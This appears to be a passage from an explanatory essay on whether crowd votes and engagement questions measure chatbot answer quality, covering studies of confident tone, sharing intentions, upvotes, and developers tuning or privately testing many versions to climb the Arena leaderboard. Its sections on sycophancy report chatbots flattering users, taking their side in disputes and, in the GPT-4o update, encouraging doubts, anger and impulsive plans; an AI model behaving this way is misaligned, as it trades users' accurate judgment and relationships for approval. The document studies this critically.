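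In July 2024 the researchers showed these pairs, without naming the chatbots, to 100 adults on a large campus in Bangalore. Their jobs ranged from researcher to kitchen worker, and they were asked which chatbot's advice they would accept. A majority favoured the advice that departed from the guidelines in at least two of the three cases.

Style can't explain this result, because the conversations were nearly identical. Participants compared the advice with the treatment they were used to. Where doctors often prescribe antibiotics for a cold, people may think the chatbot that recommends rest and steam is the one that's wrong.

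A second group of 100 people saw the same guideline advice with a short explanation added. For the cold, the explanation was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. This time preferences shifted towards the guideline advice, among people with and without a degree. The explanation may have given people the fact they needed to judge the two answers. But Raghunath and colleagues didn't add an equally confident explanation to the wrong advice, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people were persuaded because the explanation was true or just because there was one.

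### What early studies found about code and confident writing

Programmers can often test an answer by running it. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, studied how well this works, using that year's free version of ChatGPT. Their error rates are for a model that is now several generations old, but the way people judged its answers is still of interest.

The researchers checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and found mistakes in 52%. They then gave 12 programmers, most of them students, up to eight of the questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from a person. Participants could search the web and run code, but they couldn't use Stack Overflow or ChatGPT. They completed about five questions on average in the 20 minutes allowed, or roughly four minutes per pair of answers.

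The 12 participants preferred the human answer 65% of the time and ChatGPT's 35% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. The researchers had picked questions on which five of ChatGPT's eight answers were wrong, so about 63% of the preferred ones would be wrong even if correctness had no bearing on preference. The observed 77% is no better than that, although the difference means little with so few participants.

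Participants missed the errors in 39% of the wrong answers. They did worst when checking was laborious, such as when they had to run the code in a full programming environment or read long documentation. Seven of the 12 said ChatGPT's thorough, readable explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and missing an error. A study this small could easily fail to detect one.

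The comparison was also only partly blind. Kabir and colleagues gave both answers the same fonts and layout, but participants still identified the ChatGPT answer 81% of the time. Distrust of ChatGPT may therefore explain some of the preference for human answers.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They used paid crowdworkers and had models of that time write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides.

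In the first experiment, one group of workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked, and another group marked specific faults. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Because workers marked the errors, this result covers only mistakes that somebody noticed, and the real influence of factual errors on the ratings could be even weaker.

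The second experiment used hidden instructions to make the models write in an authoritative or a cautious tone. Workers marked the errors in 1,500 texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves. The workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed more in assertive texts than in cautious ones.

The problem is clearest in the cautious texts. Workers thought that these contained more factual errors than texts in the models' normal tone, but the researchers found that they contained fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong. These results exclude refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

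Overall ratings rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). That could mean that confidence impresses people, or that people describe a good text as confident. The researchers' check is stronger evidence, though they were testing their own hypothesis and didn't regard their marks as strictly unbiased.

Hosking and colleagues also included some texts that answered a different question. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, even though their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the question. People seem to form an overall impression and then rate the details to match it. Compar:IA's voters similarly called an identical text incorrect more often because it had appeared all at once. Voters asked which answer is more accurate may therefore be partly reporting which one they like.

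### Did Arena's voters get 52% of their choices wrong?

Surge AI, a company that sells expert grading of AI answers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It reported the result under the heading "52% Wrong".

In one of its examples, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches (π × 4.5²) and the rectangular pan has 117, so a cook who believed the answer would have nearly twice as much batter as the round pan was meant to hold. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene. Two examples chosen by the company can't show how often winning answers contain such errors, and the 52% figure is hard to interpret.

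Surge AI doesn't say how it selected the votes, who reviewed them, what the reviewers could look up or how it treated ties. If it picked votes that already looked suspicious, the figure is weak evidence about the rest. If it counted a disagreement whenever a user chose one answer and the reviewer would have called a tie, many of the disagreements could be minor.

If the votes were instead a random sample, and voters and reviewers both always chose A or B, two people choosing at random would disagree 50% of the time. With 500 votes, the margin of error is about four points, so 52% disagreement would mean that Arena's votes had no detectable relation to the reviewers' judgments.

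Other checks found much more agreement. In *Search Arena*, three experts reviewed 100 votes and agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 133 votes by members of the public on SciArena and judged 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. Both teams were checking their own sites, so they had an interest in a good result, and the members of the public who vote on SciArena differ from those who vote on Arena. Even so, it would be surprising if reviewers and voters agreed no more often than chance.

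Disagreement with a reviewer also doesn't prove that the voter was wrong. In SciArena, a second expert from a closely related field judged 400 of the same pairs and agreed with the first expert only 82% of the time. On questions without a single right answer, both can have good reasons for their choices. The reviewer may also know less than the voter about what the question was for.

Surge AI has a commercial reason to present Arena's voters as careless. It runs a rival leaderboard, Antidote, on which paid experts grade answers in their own fields, and it promotes Antidote as the better measure the industry needs. It also says repeatedly that Arena's visitors vote after two seconds, but gives no timing data. The 52% figure may still be correct, but readers can't check it without the list of votes and the grading rules.

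### When the preferred answer is more likely to be correct

How often the correct answer wins depends on how many voters notice the mistake in the other answer and on what the rest prefer. For example, if the wrong answer is better written, everyone who notices the mistake might vote for the correct answer, while 60% of the others vote for the wrong one.

| Voters who notice the mistake | Votes for the correct answer |
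|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 17% | 50% |
| 30% | 58% |
| 50% | 70% |

When the wrong answer is better written, the correct answer wins if more than about a sixth of voters notice the error. If only a tenth notice, it loses no matter how many people vote. When the two answers are equally well written, even a few voters who notice the error are enough to tip the result, so the correct answer can win even if most voters check nothing.

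People who know the subject should be more likely to notice which answer is correct, and SciArena's results are consistent with this. Familiarity with a subject is less reliable than knowledge of it. The people in Bangalore were familiar with colds, but they had wrongly concluded from experience that colds call for antibiotics. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a user who asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. To vote for the more accurate answer, that user would have had to give up a firm belief.

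*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how people respond to correct chatbot answers. They were more likely to accept a correct answer if they knew the topic and trusted chatbots, particularly if another AI source confirmed it. They were more likely to reject it if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, which suggests that people are poor at guessing where chatbots fail. But someone who believes everything a chatbot says would accept every correct answer. That trust would not help a voter choose between a correct answer and a wrong one, since both come from chatbots.

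Being able to test an answer helps voters only if they test it. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study had the tools to do so and still missed two-fifths of the wrong answers, mainly where testing took effort. A recipe takes an hour to try and investment advice may take years, but Arena visitors normally vote in the same session in which they read the answers. They can judge a spreadsheet formula much better because they can run it immediately.

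Users can spot some mistakes without an outside source, such as a citation number with no matching reference or a 12-line poem when they asked for 14 lines. They can still prefer an answer with a visible mistake. In another of Surge AI's examples, a user asked how to turn $1,200 into $12 billion in five years. The preferred answer gave a detailed plan, while the other explained that this would take a ten-million-fold return. Anyone could have checked that arithmetic, but the voter may not have wanted to hear it, or may have been playing along with an impossible request.

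Many votes are between answers that make no factual claims. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* fact-checked 50 conversations, most of which were about things like recipes, places to visit, feelings or moral questions. Only 12 responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most errors.

Most of those errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book attributed to a real author. Some were false statistics that reputable sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica, also repeat. A voter who looked one up could have found it confirmed and voted for the wrong answer with more confidence.

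## What do "would you read it?" and "would you share it?" measure?

Suppose the website had also asked the parent whether they would read each answer about red leaves to the end, share it, and use the chatbot again. The parent could easily have said yes to all three for the answer about the painting under the green blanket. It was short, a six-year-old would enjoy it, and a chatbot that explains things so vividly seems worth using again. The botanical mistake needn't have affected any of those replies.

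Researchers like questions such as "would you read it?" and "would you share it?" because they sound closer to behaviour than "which answer is better?", which calls for an opinion. A company that offers a chatbot depends on people reading its answers, sharing them and returning for more. Otus Web's published study includes figures for questions of this kind.

*Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys* (Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) explains why psychologists who study social media so often ask people about their behaviour instead of recording it. Experiments on a real platform are technically difficult and can raise ethical problems, and privacy rules often keep researchers from linking what people post to their age, politics or survey answers. A survey avoids these problems but collects only stated intentions.

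Asking people whether they would read or share an answer is an imperfect measure of its quality for two reasons. People may not do what they say they would, and what they do may depend on something other than quality. Recording what people actually read and share solves only the first problem. For example, even an exact count of shares doesn't show whether the answer was true.

### Reading: short, intriguing or easy

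Asking whether people would read to the end favors short answers. Suppose a tenth of the remaining readers give up every 100 words. Then 90% finish a 100-word answer and 53% finish a 600-word one, even if every sentence of the longer answer is worth reading. Votes tend to favor longer answers, which usually won in Scale AI's app. The same pair of answers could therefore have one winner on "which is better?" and another on "would you read it to the end?"

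"Would you read it?" is also a slightly odd question in a side-by-side study, because voters have already read or skimmed both answers to compare them. They have to imagine coming across the answer in ordinary life, perhaps on a phone while doing something else.

Curiosity can make people want to read on even if they don't think the text is any better. *Quality Perceptions and Intended Engagement in Response to AI-Generated and AI-Assisted News* (Gilardi, Di Lorenzo and colleagues, 2024) found this among 599 adults in German-speaking Switzerland. Each person read two excerpts about Swiss politics, each cut off at 150 words. One group read articles from the public broadcaster SRF, another read ChatGPT's rewrites of them, and a third read articles ChatGPT wrote from only the headline and opening lines.

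Participants rated the excerpts for expertise, readability and credibility before learning how the researchers had produced them. The groups' ratings were so similar that the researchers could rule out differences of more than 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then revealed ChatGPT's role and asked participants whether they would continue reading. Willingness was 0.57 points higher among those who had read the rewritten articles, and 0.70 points higher among those who had read articles ChatGPT had written itself, than among those who had read SRF's articles.

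Gilardi and colleagues suggest that people were curious about the AI articles or wanted to look for signs that a machine wrote them. The groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to read AI-generated news in future, so the interest didn't clearly extend beyond these articles. In a blind comparison, people don't learn the source, so learning that an AI wrote an answer can't make them curious. But an unexpected claim can, and "the red was there all summer" is more likely to make someone want to read on than a sentence about pigments.

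The ratings in this experiment also measured only perceived quality. ChatGPT wrote the third group's articles from a headline and a few lines, so it may have made up some details. Readers found these articles as credible as the journalists' work.

People may also want to read an answer because it saves them effort. CJR's *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026) describes two interview studies of people who use AI to follow the news. All 20 participants in a Northwestern University study preferred AI to going directly to news publishers. Nick Hagar, one of the researchers, said the participants knew the answers weren't perfect but found the convenience worth it for most purposes. In the other study, 53 people said they liked tailoring the information to their interests. Both groups also liked avoiding the adverts and paywalls on publishers' sites.

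Samples this small can't show how common the attitude is, but they show that people can knowingly choose a source that makes mistakes. Someone who wants the gist of a budget speech may reasonably accept the risk of a wrong figure to save 20 minutes. Hagar's participants still turned to established outlets for high-stakes stories. Their willingness to read AI answers reflects this trade-off, so it reveals little about how many errors the answers contain.

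Some participants may also have underestimated the errors. They looked for familiar names such as CNN among the citations and trusted the AI answer because they trusted the outlet, often without clicking the link. As the votes on Search Arena showed, a cited page can be real and still not support the claim.

None of these researchers recorded what people went on to read. A website could track how far visitors scroll and how long they stay, which would show whether they read what they said they would. But people may stay a long time because an answer is absorbing or because it is hard to follow, so even exact reading times would be a poor measure of quality.

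### Sharing: who is going to see it?

Mosleh and colleagues compared what people say they would share with what gets shared on Twitter. They took political headlines from two earlier surveys in which 993 Americans had said whether they would consider sharing each one. They found nearly 70 of the headlines on Twitter and counted the posts and reposts.

Headlines that more people said they would share had also spread further on Twitter. The correlation was 0.44 in the paper's abstract and 0.47 in its main text, so the survey answers accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of shares. Headlines had about ten times as many shares when stated willingness to share them was 17 to 20 percentage points higher.

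This is fairly good evidence that a survey can identify which headlines will spread further, but it doesn't show that the percentages are realistic. If 30% of people say they would share one headline and 15% say they would share another, but only 0.3% and 0.15% actually do, the survey has ranked the headlines correctly but overstated sharing a hundredfold. A claim that "40% would share this answer" is therefore most informative when compared with the figure for another answer in the same survey.

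The study also compared headlines rather than people, so it can't show whether the individuals who said yes were the ones who shared. Earlier research that Mosleh and colleagues cite matched people's survey answers to their accounts, but the questions were about how often they posted, not what they would post. People who said they tweeted once a day averaged 1.23 tweets a day, but Facebook users substantially overestimated how often they shared.

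The gap between sharing and accuracy is much wider. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, showed about 1,000 Americans 36 political headlines, half true and half false. They randomly assigned participants to say either whether each headline was accurate or whether they would consider sharing it.

| | Increase in "accurate" | Increase in "would consider sharing" |
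|---|---|---|
| Headline is true rather than false | 55.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Headline suits the person's party | 10.1 points | 19.3 points |

People could usually tell true headlines from false ones, but this had little effect on what they were willing to share. One false headline reported the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Among Republicans, 15.7% of those who judged its accuracy believed it, while 51.1% of those asked about sharing said they would consider sharing it. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* reports a similar gap for headlines about the pandemic.

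Most participants nevertheless said it was important to share only accurate news. Pennycook and colleagues think people care about accuracy but often have something else in mind when they share, such as pleasing their followers or showing which side they are on. They tested this by asking some people to rate the accuracy of one non-political headline before saying what they would share. In two experiments, the difference between these people's willingness to share true and false headlines was 2.0 and 2.4 times as large as in the group that had not rated a headline first.

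In another experiment, participants judged the accuracy of each headline just before deciding whether to share it. Based on the change in their answers, the researchers attributed about half of the willingness to share false headlines to inattention, a third to mistaken belief and a sixth to people knowingly sharing something false. The team also sent private messages to Twitter users who had shared links to two untrustworthy sites, asking them to judge the accuracy of one headline. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* reports that these users then shared news from more reliable sources.

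The order of the questions can therefore change the result. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation*, Chinese readers judged whether a claim was true before saying whether they would share it, and they were more willing to share the false claims they had believed. If a chatbot study asks "which answer is more accurate?" just before "which would you share?", the replies about sharing may follow accuracy more closely than people's ordinary sharing does.

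True headlines did better than false ones in Mosleh and colleagues' data, both in the surveys and on Twitter. This is compatible with the small effect of truth in the later experiment. Averaging over Democrats and Republicans largely cancels out the effect of party, which makes the smaller effect of truth easier to see. One of the two surveys also told participants that a fact-checking site had checked three-quarters of the headlines, which may have made them think about accuracy.

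These experiments only partly apply to chatbot answers. The correlation of about 0.45 is for American political headlines, and there is no particular reason to expect the same figure for recipes or tax advice. Party loyalty would also matter much less, because few questions to chatbots are political. The audience probably still affects what people would share. The parent might read the blanket story to their daughter and send the other answer to a friend who teaches biology. If a survey asks "would you share this?" without saying with whom, each voter has to imagine an audience, so two voters who like the same answer may reply differently.

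People also rarely share answers on some subjects, however good the answers are. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a debt may get the help they need and tell nobody. Share rates therefore depend heavily on the query set, and a study with many questions about fun facts will produce higher rates than a study of medical questions.

Reminders about accuracy would probably help less with chatbot answers than with headlines, because errors in chatbot answers are often much harder to spot. The reminders worked on headlines because people could recognise many of the false ones once they thought about it. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, a review of this research, reports that the average judgment of a small group of ordinary people can agree with fact-checkers as well as fact-checkers agree with each other. A reminder would not have helped the parent if they did not know when leaves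 make their red pigment.

### What earns upvotes on question-and-answer sites

Upvotes on question-and-answer sites are real behaviour rather than stated intentions, and people give them to answers rather than headlines. For *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions from Quora, Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese site similar to Quora. For a detailed comparison, they chose 900 questions and took four answers to each, from the least upvoted to the most.

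A language model scored every answer on three qualities: logic (claims, evidence and explanations), affect (emotions and appeals to shared values) and expression (readability, striking phrasing and quotable lines). Its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 100 questions. The researchers also asked AI models to answer the same questions at four target levels of engagement, to see what they would change to attract more votes. The table shows rank correlations for the real answers and for those by DeepSeek, one of the models.

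| Answers | Questions | Logic | Affect | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, by upvotes | Subjective | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Real, by upvotes | Objective | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's, by target level | Subjective | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek's, by target level | Objective | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Answers with more upvotes tended to be more expressive and slightly more emotional, with slightly less explicit reasoning, though all these relationships are weak and the one with emotion is close to zero. But DeepSeek added a great deal of explicit reasoning when it aimed for higher engagement. AI judges did worse than chance at picking the most upvoted of four answers. The best of the four judges was right 16% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. A study that uses an AI judge to predict engagement could therefore be badly wrong about what people will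 do.

Upvotes also depend on how many people see an answer. An answer seen by 10,000 people and upvoted by 1% of them gets 100 votes, while one seen by 1,000 people and upvoted by 5% gets only 50. Zhang and colleagues compared answers only with others to the same question, which prevents a popular question from inflating the result. An answer still has an advantage if it was posted early, has a well-known author or appears high on the page.

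The upvotes also don't show which answers were correct. The logic score doesn't either, because it measures how much explicit argument an answer contains. An answer can argue carefully from a false premise, and a one-line joke can be right. The weak negative correlation between upvotes and logic scores therefore means that visible reasoning did little to attract votes, not that people upvote falsehoods.

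In a blind test of stated intentions, the researchers also showed 100 students pairs of answers, one from a real user and one from an AI model, and asked which they would prefer to "like or endorse". Most students preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of the 134 pairs that used unedited AI answers, with a margin of error of about eight points.

This seems to conflict with the upvotes, since the AI answers contained a lot of explicit reasoning. People may say they would endorse a well-argued answer and then upvote a witty one. But the AI answers also differed from the real ones in other ways, and the students read two full answers side by side, whereas visitors to these sites often scroll past many. Researchers would need to show both groups the same answers to measure the gap between intention and behaviour.

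### Returning: the appeal of being told you are right

Flattery can make people want to use a chatbot again. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

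In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute, such as a quarrel over household chores. The disputes came from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person in the participant's role to be wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

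In their preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) give detailed results for one of the imagined-dispute experiments and for the live chats. The table shows how the average ratings of people who got the flattering version differed from the other group's.

| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the model for similar questions | +13% | +13% |
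| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

People who used the flattering version of the chatbot were less willing to repair a relationship than people who used the other version, but more willing to return to the chatbot. They also rated its responses as better, so asking about quality directly would not have exposed the problem. In written comments, both groups called their chatbot objective, fair or honest about equally often.

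A forum's verdict on a family quarrel is a much less certain standard than a botanist's marking sheet, and an apology isn't always the right outcome. But the imagined disputes still separate preference from an independent judgment, because people preferred the reply that contradicted the forum's verdict.

A weakness of the live experiment is that neither chatbot was neutral. One was told to take the user's side and the other to find fault, so some of the 13% may reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, more than the third expected if all three were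 equally attractive.

Those people were especially likely to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging chatbot to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. Feeling understood may be a large part of what makes an answer useful to someone who is upset, but it may make poor advice more attractive to someone deciding whether to apologise.

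Willingness to return can also change while a chatbot's influence stays the same. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, people were less inclined to return to a chatbot after seeing a label that disclosed its flattery, or a stronger label that also warned of harm to relationships and well-being. The stronger label also lowered ratings of the chatbot's quality by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither label reliably changed how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, and people felt just as understood as without a label. A drop in willingness to return therefore doesn't show that users have become better at resisting bad advice.

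All of these experiments measured what people said they would do, and none tracked which chatbot they used afterwards. In daily life, habit, price and whatever is already on their phone also affect that choice.

Even counts of real visits can favour the chatbot that gave the wrong answer. A person whose spreadsheet formula fails may return three times to get it fixed, while a person whose formula works may not need to come back that day. Visit counts are better evidence of quality if people have tested the earlier answers and have an easy alternative. A cook who tries a chatbot's cake recipe, likes the cake and asks for another recipe a month later knows how the first recipe turned out, which a voter can't know after two minutes of reading.

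### An unread answer helps nobody

Engagement is still worth measuring because a correct answer can't help people who stop reading after the first paragraph, and health advice reaches fewer people if nobody shares it. In CJR's report, the researcher Marianne Aubin Le Quéré suggested that well-designed chatbots could help audiences follow the news, particularly younger people who feel overwhelmed by its volume and negativity. Without an easy summary, these readers may skip the news altogether rather than read a better article.

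Suppose 100 people ask whether their landlord can keep their deposit. A dense answer covers all five points they need, but only 40 people read it, so readers take in 200 points in total. A shorter answer covers three of the points, and 80 people read it, so they take in 240. If the missing points matter less than the others, the shorter answer does more good, even though a lawyer would mark it as less complete. An expert who grades only the text would miss this benefit, because experts are paid to read the whole answer.

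The calculation changes if the shorter answer gives a false deadline for claiming the deposit back. The 80 people who read it may lose their money, compared with 40 if it had been as dull as the other answer, and sharing it adds to that number. Willingness to read, share or return can help a researcher choose between two sound answers. If nobody has checked the answers, a high score may only mean that more people will see a mistake.

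## What happens when developers build versions to win the vote?

A high rank brings a developer publicity and customers, so some developers aim for votes directly. They can train a model to write what voters like. They can also test many versions in private and publish only the one with the best score, which can raise a model's rank even if all the versions are equally good.

### Two models that pleased people too well

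On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. The announcement, quoted in the software developer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, advertised an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version". That score placed it second, but it wasn't the version people could download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

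Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving Meta's experimental version of Llama 4, including the questions, answers and votes. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and announced a change to its rules. Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the existing rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had also put the word "Experimental" in the model's name, and explained that it experiments with many versions.

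The score of 1,417 accurately recorded voters' preference for the experimental version's answers, but advertising it alongside a different model was misleading. The drop to 32nd place doesn't show how much emoji and bold text influenced the votes, since the two versions may have differed in other ways too.

Later that month OpenAI had a related problem that didn't involve a leaderboard. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its training had begun to reward answers partly based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which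 had limited flattery.

Before the release, the new version had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results, a decision it later called wrong. A larger A/B test would probably not have changed the outcome, because it would have shown more precisely that people liked the new version.

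### The best of ten equal versions

Suppose a developer enters ten versions of a model under ten code names, and voters would like all ten equally in the long run. Their scores will still differ by chance, because each comes from a limited number of votes. If the developer publishes only the highest score, readers see the one that benefited most from chance.

The gain depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score. If the errors follow a bell curve, each has a 93.3% chance of being below 1.5 standard errors. The chance that all ten are below that level is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so in about half of such tests the best score is more than 1.5 standard errors too high. The average excess is 1.54 standard errors, so with a standard error of 10 points the developer gains about 15 points from luck.

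| Equal versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Gain if the standard error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten versions. Going from one version to ten adds 15 points, while going from ten to 50 adds seven more.

A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a short test. For a model evenly matched with its opponents, the standard error is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of decisive votes, so about 1,200 decisive votes give an error of 10 points. Arena can list a model after 1,000 votes. A gain of 15 points is twice the gap between the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026.

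### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers were choosing among private versions of their models on Arena. They combined data on 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

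The team looked for private versions by collecting about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and recording the unnamed models' replies to questions about their identity. It counted 27 private versions from Meta, just before the Llama 4 release, ten from Google, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images.

The private scores were unpublished, so the researchers ran their own test. They entered two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four models between them. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

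Arena correctly replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary chance, since their error margins overlapped. With margins of about 21 points either way, identical copies should differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the higher score is exploiting chance differences.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the gain. A simulation in the main text of *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts it at about 50 points for the best of 20 versions, but a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 for the best of ten. Arena objected that these figures depend on how widely the simulated versions' scores vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. The objection is fair, because a gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires a standard deviation of 27 points between the versions'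 scores, while a gain of 100 from ten requires 65.

Arena itself estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For 50 equally good versions with 3,000 decisive votes each, the formula above gives 14 points, or about 12 if a third of the votes are ties that count as half-wins. Arena's figure is therefore plausible for equally good versions, but real candidates usually differ in quality.

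### Do fresh votes remove the advantage?

Arena also argues that the selection bias soon disappears, because visitors keep voting on a model after its release. The new votes are unaffected by the luck that got the version chosen, so they move its score back towards its true level.

An inflated score falls toward its true value as fresh votes come in. Suppose a version's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes, and Arena keeps those votes in the score. After 2,000 fresh votes, the expected excess is 11 × 3,000 / 5,000, or 6.6 points. After 27,000, it is 1.1 points. In 2025 Arena planned to mark a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. In this example, Arena would have removed the mark while more than half the excess remained. The developer would also have announced the version's rank by then.

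Fresh votes remove only the part of the winning version's lead that came from luck. Suppose the true strengths of ten versions have a standard deviation of 15 points and each score has a standard error of 10. The version with the best score will be about 28 points above the average on its first test. On average, 19 of those points are real and nine are luck, so with enough fresh votes its lead over the average would fall to about 19 points.

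Arena considers the remaining 19 points a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But "best" here means the version that voters prefer. If one candidate is more accurate and another more flattering, the developer may release the flattering one, and collecting new votes won't reveal the mistake. Testing many versions can therefore tune a model to voters' tastes even if the developer never trains it on their votes.

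### Who gets the data, and who knew the rules?

Developers also learn from what visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, shared 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open code and data shared 8.9%. A developer that runs its own model for Arena sees every question sent to that model, while one whose model runs on another company's servers could request only 20% of the data. Private versions also bring in more questions. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

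Arena objected to the paper's figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own as 40.9%. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the 8.8% covers only fully open models. Adding the paper's two categories of open model gives 38.6%, which is close to Arena's figure.

On their busiest days, individual OpenAI and Google models appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, against 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience. It is less clear whether the imbalance is fair. Arena's reweighting can keep the scores fair, but the other developers still miss out on users' questions.

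Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training models on different mixtures of Arena data and other examples. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% lifted the win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show a gain with human voters. The researchers point to a 98.6% correlation between the ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but it may not hold for models trained to do well on this kind of question.

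Arena has since produced better evidence that training on votes raises a model's rank, this time with people as the judges. In October 2026 Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its own votes, combined with explicit scoring criteria. One of these generators, FLUX.2-dev, reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. The scoring criteria may have contributed, and the result may not apply to text.

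Whether Arena favoured the large companies is also still disputed. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an unstated policy that only some developers knew about. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. But Arena also promised to say explicitly in future that developers may test multiple versions, so the earlier policy may not have made this clear.

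### Arena's rules and customers in late 2026

Arena's listing rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, address the Maverick problem. A listed model must have downloadable weights, a public programming interface or a public service such as an app. A developer can also launch a model on Arena first, but it must release the model elsewhere within two weeks and confirm in writing that the two versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public one. The rules do not prohibit developers from tuning the public version to win votes.

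Developers can still test unreleased versions privately. Each version gets its own anonymous label, Arena shares the result privately, and the developer can withdraw the version before the test is finished. Developers can't stop the test of a public model this way, and Arena publishes its score whatever the result. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score and to limit developers to, for example, three private versions at a time. The rules include neither measure, and only the system's capacity limits the number of private versions. Up to 80% of comparisons may include an unreleased model.

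Arena did adopt or extend some other safeguards. It keeps a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing while only 47 were officially retired. It also marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary after release, whereas before it did so only when there were more than ten versions. The mark stays until there are "enough fresh votes", but the rules don't specify a number.

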